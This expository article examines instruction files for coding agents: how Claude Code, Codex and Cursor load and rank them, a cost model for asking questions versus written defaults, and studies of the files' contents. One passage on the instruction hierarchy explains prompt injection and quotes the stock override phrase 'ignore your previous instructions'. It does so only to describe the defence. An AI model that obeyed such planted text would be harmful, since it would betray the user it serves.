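# Project instruction files as standing signals of quality expectations for coding agents

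## What instruction files are and how they reach the agent

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read a repository (a project's folder of code, with its history), edit files and run commands until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor editor are examples. Before the model receives a task, the program looks for certain text files, called instruction files, and gives their contents to the model as instructions. The common ones are AGENTS.md, which many tools share, CLAUDE.md, which belongs to Claude Code, and Cursor's rules. All are plain text with light formatting, and a developer can write anything in them.

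Instruction files save developers typing and let them settle questions that task descriptions rarely cover. "Add a CSV export to the invoices page" leaves open whether the export needs tests, what should happen when an invoice has no customer, and whether anyone will have to maintain the code in two years. The developer usually has answers in mind, and can write them down once in an instruction file as defaults for every task. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much of those answers a file written months earlier can convey, and when the agent would do better to ask.

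### A sample file

This invented AGENTS.md belongs to a small billing service written in Python:

```
# AGENTS.md

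## Setup
- Install dependencies: `uv sync`
- Run the tests: `uv run pytest`
- Request handlers live in `src/billing/handlers/`

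## Tests
- Add or update tests for every change in behaviour.
- Run the full test suite before you finish.

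## Style
- Put type hints on every public function.
- Use `logging`, never `print`.

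## Production standards
- Customers pay real money through this service.
  Validate every request and return a clear error.
- Do not remove or rename a published API field.
- Ask before you add a production dependency.
```

The lines under "Setup" are facts that save the agent a search. If one is wrong, the agent soon finds out because the command fails or the folder isn't there. Most of the other lines are quality expectations, meaning things the developer wants from the code beyond working today. An agent could ignore all of these expectations and still build the export and pass every existing test. If it left out validation the developer wanted, no error message would appear.

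The distinction isn't always clear. "Run the full test suite" is a command, but its purpose is to set a standard of care. "Use `logging`, never `print`" could be a preference for all future code, or just a description of the code when someone wrote the line. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, distinguish rules for the agent from descriptions of the code, and point out that an agent could check a description against the code. The last line of the sample is different again because it only specifies when the agent should ask. A nearly identical line appears among the example preferences in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the manual page for Codex.

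The sample on the format's own website, AGENTS.md, has the same mixture. Most of it consists of commands for a JavaScript project, but one line is an instruction to add tests for any changed code "even if nobody asked", which is an explicit standing default. The site's suggested sections on code style, testing and security are all optional.

Anthropic advises developers to write verifiable instructions, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". This works well for indentation but is harder to apply to "return a clear error", because two competent programmers may disagree about what counts as clear. Much of what people mean by production quality is open to the same kind of disagreement.

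### How the tools find and combine the files

A model's context is all the text it receives, and each tool loads instruction files into that context in its own way. For example, a developer might have a personal file in their home folder, a project file at the root of the repository, and another file in the subfolder `services/payments/`, where the team has stricter rules.

Codex assembles its instructions once, when it starts. According to OpenAI, it reads the personal file (`~/.codex/AGENTS.md`) first, then the file at the project root, then at most one file from each folder on the way down to the one where the developer launched Codex. It joins the texts in that order, separated by blank lines. A file named `AGENTS.override.md` replaces the `AGENTS.md` in the same folder. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends the personal file for preferences such as verbosity and review style, and the repository's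 files for team rules.

Codex can miss some of the developer's rules in two ways. It stops searching at the launch folder, so if a developer starts it at the root and then asks for a change to the payments code, it won't have loaded the payments rules at start-up. It also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the developer raises the limit. Because it works from the root downwards, it leaves out the files nearest the work first.

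Claude Code likewise goes from the broadest file to the narrowest. It loads a file that the organisation's administrators manage, if one exists, then the personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, then every CLAUDE.md from the top of the file system down to the launch folder. A private `CLAUDE.local.md`, which the developer keeps out of version control, follows the shared file in the same folder. When the agent first reads or edits another file in a subfolder during the work, Claude Code adds that subfolder's CLAUDE.md. The developer who starts at the root and later moves to payments therefore still gets the payments rules, but not at launch.

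According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if the launch folder and the folders above it contain no project CLAUDE.md and no `CLAUDE.local.md`. So a developer who creates a `CLAUDE.local.md` to note the address of a test database also stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md, including its testing rules, in their own sessions unless they change a setting.

A standard that has to hold through hours of unattended work is safer in the root file than in the chat. When a long session fills the context, Claude Code can compact the conversation, and it then rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost.

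Cursor keeps its project rules as separate files in a folder named `.cursor/rules`, each with a short header that controls when the rule applies. Cursor's *Rules* gives four possibilities:

- the rule applies to every chat session;
- it applies when a file that matches a given pattern is in the context;
- the agent reads a one-line description of the rule and decides whether it is relevant;
- the developer mentions the rule by name.

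In Cursor, personal rules apply across a developer's projects, and companies on the larger plans can add team rules from a dashboard. Cursor puts the text of the applicable rules at the start of the context. It also accepts AGENTS.md files, in the project root or in subfolders, and handles CLAUDE.md files the same way.

A rule tied to a file pattern is a scoped rule. Claude Code has these too, in `.claude/rules/`. In June 2026, an example in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* required input validation on all API endpoints and was scoped to `src/api/**/*.ts`, which matches every TypeScript file under `src/api`. An agent that edits a documentation script never sees the rule. But because patterns match file paths, a throwaway prototype and a production endpoint in the same folder get the same rules, though the developer may want very different things from them. To match instructions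 to the kind of task, both tools rely on the agent's judgement. Cursor's agent uses the descriptions of its rules, while Claude Code has "skills", packages of instructions that load when the developer invokes them or the model finds them relevant.

The makers also recommend scoping as a way to keep files short. Anthropic recommends keeping a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because, it says, longer files reduce adherence. Cursor recommends keeping a rule under 500 lines. It also advises developers to leave whole style guides to a linter (a program that checks code style mechanically), since it says the agent already knows common conventions. If that is right, the expectations worth writing down are those that differ from common practice.

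### Which instruction wins

All three tools merge the instruction files they find. Except where Codex uses an override file, they keep a general rule even when a more specific one contradicts it, so both rules end up in the context. "Precedence" between them mostly means which rule the tool's maker expects the model to follow.

| Source of the rule | Personal file against project file | Root file against subfolder file |
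|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md website | No rule | The file closest to the edited file wins |
| Codex | The project file wins, because it comes later | The file closer to the launch folder wins |
| Claude Code | The model may follow either | The model may follow either, though the subfolder's file comes later |
| Cursor | The project rule wins; a team rule outranks both | The more specific file wins |

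Codex and Claude Code arrange personal and project files in the same order, but OpenAI and Anthropic describe the effect differently. OpenAI writes that files nearer the launch folder override earlier guidance because they appear later in the prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly told users that loading personal rules first gave project rules higher priority. It has since withdrawn that claim, and the current text states that neither set overrides the other and that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two instructions conflict. Position in the context may well have some effect, but a team that needs a particular rule followed is safer removing the contradiction than relying on the order.

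The AGENTS.md website gives a rule for conflicts between an instruction file and what the developer types: "explicit user chat prompts override everything". OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Cursor's pages on instruction files rank the files only against each other. The website's rule is sensible, and most developers presumably expect it to hold, but it is a convention for tool makers that nothing in the file format enforces. It also covers only explicit prompts. A request for "a quick script to check one number" doesn't mention tests, so under a literal reading of the convention it doesn't override a testing rule in the file.

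Instruction files don't force an agent to comply. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who need a guarantee to hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points regardless of what the model does. A hook can run the test suite before every commit, but it can't assess the quality of the tests.

### Instruction and information

Where the text arrives in the context also affects how much weight the model gives it. A model's context is a series of messages with different roles. The system message comes from the maker of the product, user messages come from the user or from the program on the user's behalf, and tool output is what the agent gets back when it opens a file, runs a command or fetches a web page. Model developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of tool output, an ordering called the instruction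 hierarchy. Its main purpose is to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a sentence such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires them to follow a "clearly defined chain of command". OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level that settles conflicts between them. Under the same framework, OpenAI expects a model doing agentic work to fill in details its instructions leave open, while taking care over real-world side effects. The first version of the Model Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions in tool output as information, not as instructions to follow.

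Xu and Wu reconstructed what the model receives in Claude Code, in this order:

1. The system prompt, written by Anthropic.
2. A user message that the program inserts before the task. It opens with a preamble, followed by the personal CLAUDE.md and then the project's CLAUDE.md.
3. The task as the developer typed it.
4. The existing code, file by file, as tool output when the agent opens it.

The preamble in the second item introduces the text as codebase and user instructions, tells the model to be sure to adhere to them, and continues: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." Codex puts AGENTS.md into the same kind of user message, with a heading that gives the project's path and a tag that marks the content as instructions, but without the emphatic wording. Anthropic's wording for the model is much stronger than its wording for users,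 which describes the file as only context. The two are compatible because the program firmly orders the model to follow the file but does not check whether it does.

A project's existing code shows what quality a team expects, including how it names things, reports errors and writes tests, and is often fuller evidence than the instruction file. But the model receives the code as tool output and a line in CLAUDE.md as an instruction. Models are trained to favour the instruction when the two disagree, and in Xu and Wu's experiment both agents mostly followed an outdated file that contradicted the code. Xu and Wu infer that the hierarchy is the cause, based on published work on training and the agents' behaviour. Their inference fits what is known, including that Codex followed the file without any emphatic preamble.

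If they are right, the same sentence should carry different weight depending on how it reaches the agent. For example, a CLAUDE.md might contain only a request to read AGENTS.md, or only an import line (`@AGENTS.md`), and the two look almost the same to a person. Anthropic notes that with the request, Claude sees the second file only if it decides to open it, and the contents then arrive as the output of a file-reading tool. With the import line, the program itself inserts the text among the instructions.

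The hierarchy is less helpful when the instruction file conflicts with the developer's own prompt. Claude Code and Codex both send the file and the typed task as user messages, which rank equally, so the model has to judge from the wording which one the developer meant to prevail. A developer can give a rule higher priority by adding it to Claude Code's system prompt with a launch option, which Anthropic considers better suited to scripts and automation than to interactive work.

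### Origin and spread

Instruction files began as features of individual products. Cursor's older format was a single `.cursorrules` file at the root of a project. By September 2025, Cursor's *Project Rules* listed that format as deprecated in favour of a folder of separate rules. GitHub's Copilot had its own file, and Claude Code had CLAUDE.md. *AGENTS.md as an Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that teams using several tools kept several files with largely the same content, and that these files diverged.

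AGENTS.md was an attempt to end the duplication. Its website, online by August 2025, credits the makers of the coding tools Codex, Amp, Jules, Cursor and Factory. At the end of that month, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for the format, including nested files. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, co-founded by OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block. The new foundation now looks after AGENTS.md, which was one of its three founding projects.

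Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was slower to adopt AGENTS.md. As late as June 2026, its documentation stated that it read CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md, and advised users to import one file into the other. On 18 September 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md. Five days later, Anthropic extended this to sessions run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and to sessions with telemetry switched off.

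The best figures on adoption come from Sharma (2026), *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*. Sharma used GitHub's code search to count files in public repositories, excluding forks (copies of other repositories) and archived projects. On 27 November 2026 the search returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. Fewer repositories, 719,000, had an AGENTS.md at the root, because large projects often keep one file per package. The search also found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a root CLAUDE.md than a root AGENTS.md. The search counts files regardless of their content or use, so a careful page of testing standards counts the same as a file that an agent generated and nobody read again.

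Sharma also examined the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub, which are less likely to be hobby projects. In November 2026, 52 of them had at least one instruction file, up from 47 two months earlier, and the Linux kernel was among the new adopters. Agents now write some of the text. In those 52 projects, 15.3% of the commits that changed an instruction file came from an agent's account or named an AI co-author. The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't disclose AI help. Some of the instructions an agent receives may therefore be another model's approximation of what the developer expects, which the developer approved with varying care.

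At the end of September 2026, however, the maintainers of openai/codex, the repository of Codex itself, deleted its root AGENTS.md and all its other local guidance for agents. *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a compressed style guide in the root file for the project's programming interface, with details such as the suffix for each kind of type name and the format of timestamps. Sharma reports the deletion but gives no reason for it.

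## When a written default can replace a question: the reasoning

A team can also convey its quality expectations by letting the agent ask the developer clarifying questions about the current task, such as whether the invoice export needs tests. The answer is usually better information than an instruction written months earlier, because it concerns the task at hand. But the developer has to stop and answer, on this task and again on the next. The choice between asking and a written default therefore depends largely on whether the better answers justify the repeated interruptions.

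### The cost of asking and the cost of a file

Suppose a developer gives the agent *n* tasks, and each question takes *q* minutes of the developer's time. Writing the file and keeping it up to date takes *K* minutes in all. On a share *p* of the tasks, the right standard differs from the one in the file, and each time the agent works to the wrong standard the loss is *L* minutes. Then:

- asking on every task costs *nq*;
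- relying on the file alone costs *K* + *npL*.

The file can only produce a net saving if *pL*, the average loss per task, is below *q*. It then saves *q* − *pL* on each task and offsets *K* after *K*/(*q* − *pL*) tasks. If *pL* is above *q*, every further task adds to the deficit.

In this invented example, a developer has 100 tasks. Each question takes 2 minutes, the file takes 80 minutes, one task in ten is an exception to the file, and each error adds 15 minutes.

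| Policy | File | Questions | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on every task | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 minutes |
| File alone | 80 | 0 | 150 | 230 minutes |
| File, plus questions on 20 doubtful tasks | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 minutes |

Using the file alone takes the most time here, and it would match constant asking only at 160 tasks. If one task in five were an exception, the average loss would be 3 minutes per task, compared with 2 for a question, so the file alone would take longer than asking no matter how many tasks there were.

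The last policy in the table takes the least time because its 20 questions cover 8 of the 10 exceptions. A question is worth asking when the chance that the file is wrong for that task exceeds *q*/*L*, about 13% here. That chance is 40% for the doubtful tasks and 2.5% for the other 80. The agent has to choose its questions well, though. If it picked 20 tasks at random, its questions would catch two exceptions on average, which would save 30 minutes but take 40. The questions must catch at least three exceptions to beat the file alone, and at least five to beat constant asking. Eight may be optimistic, because methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way of selecting questions for coding agents.

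Decision theorists call *pL* the expected value of perfect information, the most that a correct answer is worth before one has it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure for agents. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its final choice, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. The paper's three factors, ambiguity, task risk and the burden on the user, correspond closely to *p*, *L* and *q*. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used older models and tasks such as guessing games, medical diagnosis and online shopping.

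None of those tasks was coding, which is harder in one respect. Dong and colleagues gave their agent the stakes as a number, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. In a repository, the agent has to estimate *L* itself, and it may not know what would break if the code failed. OpenAI's Model Spec leaves this to judgement. Under it, models should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

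The approach is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds. A developer does roughly the same in words by writing a line such as "Ask before you add a production dependency".

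Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. This advice only partly applies to code. A small change is easier to undo than a large one, but it may still be the wrong change, such as a payment handler without validation.

### Questions with variable costs and wrong answers

A flat two minutes per question is a simplification. For one person overseeing several agents, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separately counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. An agent that asks early can carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, so waiting may delay the task only a little. The same person also has to answer every agent's questions, and in the paper's model no policy that considers each task in isolation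 is optimal. For a developer running five agents, a line in a file that makes one question unnecessary also shortens the queue for the others, so the simple comparison understates the benefit of files.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' model can also search for the answer, for example in a project's tests or issue history. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Eventually the agent does better to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct, which is doubtful for quality expectations. An old issue may record a standard that the team has since dropped, and the agent could easily mistake it for a current one.

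The comparison also assumes that developers answer correctly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, allows for wrong answers. It shows that asking is worthwhile only if the chance of error without a question exceeds the burden of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If one answer in twenty is wrong in the example above, the threshold for a question rises from 13% to 18%. Constant asking then takes 275 minutes, longer than using the file alone. The two policies take equal time when two answers in a hundred are wrong.

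*CAPTURE* presents its theorem as a claim about what a question can achieve and gives no evidence on how accurate real answers are. The proof also requires errors to be equally likely in both directions, but a developer in a hurry probably declines needed tests more often than they request unnecessary ones.

Some people also lack the knowledge to answer well. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) modelled whether employers should enrol staff in a pension plan automatically or make each person decide. Requiring a decision was best when employees' needs varied widely and they tended to procrastinate, but limited financial knowledge favoured a default. Likewise, someone who has never run a production service may have no good answer to a question about error handling, and an instruction file written by a more experienced colleague could serve them better.

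### Building too much and building too little

The worked example treats every error as equally bad. In practice, if the agent builds too much, the developer who set the task loses time right away, waiting for tests they didn't want and then reading them. If it builds too little, the harm comes later and often falls on someone else, such as the colleague on call when the service fails or a customer who is charged twice.

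Suppose eight of the ten exceptions are quick scripts that the agent overbuilds, which wastes 5 minutes each time. The other two are payment changes that need more care than the file demands, and each of those wastes 55 minutes. The total is still 150 minutes and the average still 15. Now suppose the 20 questions catch eight of the ten exceptions. If those eight are all scripts, the questions save 40 minutes but take 40, so there is no net saving. If they are both payment changes and six of the scripts, the questions save 140 minutes and still take 40.

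With these figures, an agent should ask only if it sees more than a 40% chance that it is about to build too much, or at least a 4% chance that it is about to build too little. A project with figures like these should have a strict instruction file, and the agent should save most of its questions for work that may need even more care. For a research prototype, the figures could easily be reversed, because people may never run most of the code again.

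Unwanted tests immediately annoy the person who maintains the file and give them a reason to relax the rule, but that person may not notice missing validation for a year.

### Three ways a file can fail

These losses would be small if developers overrode the file whenever it didn't fit, which takes only a few words in the prompt, such as "no tests needed". But people tend to leave defaults alone, as Sunstein (2012) documents in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*. For example, the standard car insurance in New Jersey was a cheaper policy without the right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania the standard policy included it, and 75% kept it. Sunstein attributes such differences partly to inertia and partly to the impression that someone sensible chose the default. Both seem likely with instruction files. A developer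 has to remember that a rule exists before they can override it, and one who joined the team later may assume there was a good reason for it. So a developer's silence about a rule is only weak evidence that they want it applied.

The file can be wrong for a task in three ways, each with a different effect on the costs.

A file becomes stale when its statements stop being true or wanted. The share of exceptions, *p*, starts low and rises as the project changes, unless the team keeps doing the upkeep included in *K*. If *p* starts at 5% and grows by one percentage point a month, it passes the 13% threshold just after eight months. From then on, asking a question is better on average than relying on the file.

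Overgeneralization is applying a rule to tasks its author did not have in mind. Here *p* can be high from the first day, but only for certain kinds of task, which the average doesn't show. In the example, an overall rate of 10% combines one group of tasks at 40% with another at 2.5%. If the two groups are in different folders, a scoped rule can separate them. Halving *p* from 10% to 5% would save 75 minutes over 100 tasks, so scoping saves time overall if it adds less than 75 minutes of writing and upkeep.

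A task conflict occurs when following the file would defeat what the developer wants from the current task. The sample AGENTS.md for the billing service contains a rule against removing a published API field. Suppose one of those fields exposes customers' home addresses, and the developer asks the agent to stop the leak. The team still wants the rule, and it was written for exactly this kind of code. Such conflicts may be so rare that *p* barely changes, but following the rule here would lose the entire value of the task. Better upkeep of the file wouldn't help, so the agent has to notice the conflict and ask, unless the developer has foreseen it.

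### Which expectations suit a file

An expectation suits a file if it is stable, shared by the team, and easy to check. Stability keeps *p* low without much upkeep. Sharing spreads *K* over more tasks. If one developer needs half a year to reach the break-even point of 160 tasks, a team of eight needs only a few weeks. Checking lowers *L* because a reviewer or a test finds the error before release. Type hints on every public function meet all three conditions, and so does the rule about published fields, since a program can compare the old interface with the new one.

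The last condition creates some tension. If a program can check an expectation completely, a linter or hook can also enforce it, and the line in the file only saves the agent a failed attempt. The file is probably most useful for stable, shared expectations that a reviewer can judge but a program can't fully verify, such as "Validate every request".

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a command whose content lawmakers settle in advance, and a standard as one whose content a court settles afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is better when the same situation keeps coming up. In an instruction file, "Use 2-space indentation" is a rule and "return a clear error" is a standard. A court decides what a legal standard requires, but the agent itself decides what "clear"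 means, and its decision stands unless a reviewer looks at the result.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that detail is a separate matter. More precise commands generally produce better behaviour, but they take more effort to write and interpret, and almost everyone may ignore extremely complex ones. A team that tries to bring *p* down to zero by adding ever finer exceptions faces the same problem.

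An instruction file is a poor place to specify how long code will be used or what breaks if it fails, because both can differ between two tasks in the same folder. Whoever wrote the file couldn't have known these things, but the developer making the request usually does. *Active Choosing or Default Rules* favours asking people under very similar conditions, when they understand the area, their situations differ, and the rule-writer lacks the information to set accurate defaults. It also warns that people may choose not to choose, and that insisting on an answer is then a form of paternalism. A developer who hands over a task and steps away may well prefer a reasonable guess to a question that stops the work.

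Even for these expectations, a file can reduce the number of questions the agent asks. A team can write down what it expects of throwaway scripts and of production code, and instruct the agent to ask which one it is building if the request doesn't say. One answer then settles what the team expects for tests, validation and documentation.

Eisele (2026), in *What Should Go in an AGENTS.md File?*, recommends a similar division. His file sets defaults for scope and style, and separately lists when to ask a question, such as when two approaches have different consequences for the product. He argues that "wrong confidence is more expensive than one extra question". That is true on tasks where the file is wrong, since in the example a mistake takes 15 minutes and a question takes 2. But the agent doesn't know in advance which tasks those are, and if it asked on all 100, the developer would spend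 200 minutes answering, compared with 150 minutes in total if the agent followed the file.

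## What developers write in the files: studies of their content

How many questions a file can save depends on what developers write in it. Since late 2025, four groups of researchers have collected instruction files from public GitHub repositories and categorized their contents. All four found more content about code style than about security. Their percentages differ widely because each group counted something different.

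### What each group counted

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. The files came from repositories that had at least five stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and to which coding agents already contribute. Two people read each file in a random sample of 332 and marked which of 16 categories it mentioned, such as testing, architecture or security. They disagreed on about a fifth of the labels, and a third person settled those. One line was enough for a category to count, so the results show how many files mention security, for example, but not how thoroughly they cover it.

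Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, counted repositories. They gathered the newer kind of Cursor rules from 401 projects, which had about 7,000 stars on average, and gave each line of text one of 20 codes. The codes fall into five themes:

- guidelines, meaning general good practice (in 89% of repositories);
- information about the project (85%);
- conventions, meaning the project's own standards for writing and arranging code (84%);
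- directives on how the model should behave (50%);
- examples (50%).

Jiang and Nam labeled the rules of 30 repositories themselves and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the rest. On those 30, the model's labels matched each researcher's almost as closely as the two researchers' labels matched each other. This result may overstate how well the model labels rules, because the examples in its prompt came from the same 30 repositories.

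For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older `.cursorrules` format, but read only 65 rule files closely, 14 of them in the newer format. Their percentages are shares of all the passages they labelled, so a long style guide in one file lowers the share for security. Most projects in the full collection are small. The median project has 29 commits (saved changes), and 68.5% of projects have a single contributor. Sun and colleagues suspect that many are toy projects.

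In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories and found instruction files in 466. They sorted the main headings of the 155 AGENTS.md files in those repositories into categories, leaving out a few files that were too old or had no headings. Because they sorted by heading, a security rule in a section called "Conventions" counted only as a convention.

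### How often developers mention each kind of quality

| Expectation | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues: share of files | Jiang and Nam: share of repositories | Mohsenimofidi and colleagues: number of headings | Sun and colleagues: share of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | 68%, with error handling | 56 | 6.0%, with error handling |
| Code style | 70.8%, with other coding advice | 65% | 50 | 30.4%, with other coding advice |
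| Maintainability | 44.6% | No separate code | Part of code style | 14.4% |
| Security | 14.8% | 34% | 6 | 4.2% |
| Performance | 14.5% | 43% | No category | Part of code style |
| User interface | 8.7% | 34% | No category | No theme |

Fewer files set a standard for tests than the high figures for testing suggest. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues define the category as procedures and commands for running automated tests, so a line such as `uv run pytest` would qualify. One of their examples, from the Compass project, gives the running time of each test suite, which is a fact, and also tells the agent to write tests "the way a user would use the application", which is a quality expectation. Only Mohsenimofidi and colleagues separated running tests from the project's approach to testing, and they found 32 headings about the first and 24 about the second. The share of files with a testing standard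 is therefore probably well below 75.9%, but no one has measured it.

For security, performance and user interface, Jiang and Nam's figures are two to four times those of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Jiang and Nam counted a mention in any of a repository's rule files, and the average repository in their sample had nearly five. Their use of a language model to label the content may also have inflated the numbers. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues tested this kind of labelling by having GPT-5 classify the 332 files that people had already classified. GPT-5 found 98% of the files that mentioned security, but 40% of the files it put in that category didn't belong there. At its error rates, it would have reported security in about 24% of the files instead of 14.8%, and performance in about 22% instead of 14.5%. It underreported maintainability, missing half the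 files that mentioned it. Jiang and Nam used a different model and counted repositories rather than files, so these error rates don't apply exactly to their study, but their figures for security and performance are probably too high.

The papers also seem to disagree about how often developers write down quality expectations, mostly because they define "non-functional requirements" differently. The term covers how well software should work, as opposed to what it should do. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who had security, performance and user interface in mind, conclude that developers rarely specify such requirements. Sun and colleagues included code quality and maintainability, and conclude that developers mention them fairly often. Nearly half the files in the first group's sample have something on maintainability.

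Even where developers mention quality, they give it little space. In Jiang and Nam's sample, testing and error handling take up 10% of the lines, code style 5%, performance 3% and security 2%, while descriptions of the project's purpose and parts take up 26%. Developers may still care about security, since a team may rely on code review or automatic scanners, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out. But an agent that has only the file can't tell whether the team uses a scanner or never considered security.

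### Vague lines and checkable ones

None of these counts separates useful lines from useless ones. Sun and colleagues quote one rule that begins "Write clean, simple, readable code" and another that says "DO NOT write complicated and confusing code". An agent probably wouldn't break either rule on purpose, and a reviewer probably couldn't settle an argument by citing one. By contrast, the AGENTS.md of Google's `adk-python` project used to require two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters, which a program can check almost instantly.

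The contrast between general and specific instructions matters more for security. Sun and colleagues found a file with the line "Security best practices are followed", and another with "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection". Laravel is a framework for building websites, and SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Both lines count as a mention of security, but the second specifies the danger and the remedy, so a reviewer can check whether each database query complies. The first leaves the agent to decide which practices are best, much as it would without a file.

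Some of the best instructions are definite without being as mechanical as an indentation rule. Compass forbids tests that find a button through its styling code, because users don't find buttons that way. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building AI applications, instructs agents to preserve the names and arguments of its public functions, and gives an example of a violation in which the argument `user_id` has been renamed `id`. The example makes the rule clearer, since "stable public interfaces" alone would leave room for argument. Half the repositories in Jiang and Nam's sample contain examples, and the true share is higher because they removed blocks of code before they counted. Some of the newer Cursor rules in Sun and colleagues' sample pair a correct example with an incorrect one.

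None of the four groups counted vague lines. The closest measure is Jiang and Nam's category for general programming advice, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns". This category covers 6% of lines and appears in 65% of repositories. They describe it as advice that any experienced developer already knows, and it presumably appears many times in models' training data too.

### Common mistakes

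dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for faults instead of topics. Programmers call a sign of probable trouble in code a "smell", and the paper extends the term to instruction files. To build a list, the researchers searched Google for advice on writing these files, read the first 30 results, kept 14, and grouped the warnings into six smells. They then looked for the six in 100 files from popular repositories, 61 of them named CLAUDE.md and 39 AGENTS.md.

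| Smell | What it means | How the researchers detected it | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Rules that a linter or similar tool already checks | Language model, then a manual check | 58 |
| Context bloat | A file so long that important lines get lost | 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for occasional tasks in a file that loads every time | Language model, then a manual check | 29 |
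| Init fossilization | A file that the agent generated at set-up and nobody revised | Only one commit in the file's history | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules that contradict each other | Language model, then a manual check | 16 |
| Blind reference | A pointer to another document with no word on what it is for | Language model, then a manual check | 14 |

The paper's abstract gives the rates from before the manual check, 62% for lint leakage and 35% for skill leakage. The model did worst on contradictions, where 12 of the 28 files it flagged were false alarms. The check covered only flagged files, so the number of cases the model missed is unknown.

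Lint leakage is the most common smell and also the most debatable. By definition it applies only if a tool already checks the rule, but the model's prompt contained the instruction file but no information about the project's tools. In a project without a linter, the instruction file might be the only place that states a rule such as "Indentation: 2 spaces". Dos Santos and colleagues see support for their view in `adk-python`, whose maintainers later removed the style guide from AGENTS.md. However, the maintainers moved it to a skill file, which the agent loads when relevant, so they evidently still wanted agents to read it, only less often.

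The Compass and LangChain rules avoid this smell, because a reviewer can judge them and an ordinary style checker can't.

Skill leakage is more about whether a standing default suits the task. Of the 29 confirmed cases, 10 concerned testing, more than any other subject. The researchers judged these test instructions useful for only some tasks, but the agent receives the file containing them for every task. The instructions would fit better in a scoped rule or a skill.

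Contradictions can affect quality expectations directly. One `.cursorrules` file in Sun and colleagues' sample requires component names to use camelCase, which starts with a lowercase letter, and later PascalCase, which starts with a capital, but gives `AuthWizard` as the example for both. An agent could guess from the example that the author wanted PascalCase. Longer files seem more likely to contain contradictions. Of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions, 13 had 200 lines or more, compared with 42 of all 100 files.

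Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one of the six smells. The list of smells comes from published advice, and dos Santos and colleagues didn't measure whether any of them makes an agent's work worse, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The test for init fossilization is especially loose, since it would flag a careful file that a developer wrote by hand last month and had no reason to change.

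### Project stage, lifespan and exceptions

An agent choosing between quick and robust work needs to know whether it is building a prototype or a product, how long people will use the code, and when a rule doesn't apply. None of the four content studies reports a category for any of these. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' 16 categories include "Project Management", which covers headings such as "Current Progress" and "Development TODOs", but it appears in only 5.4% of files. Nothing in Jiang and Nam's 20 codes, the headings that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues sorted, or the representative codes that Sun and colleagues print comes closer than a description of what the project is for.

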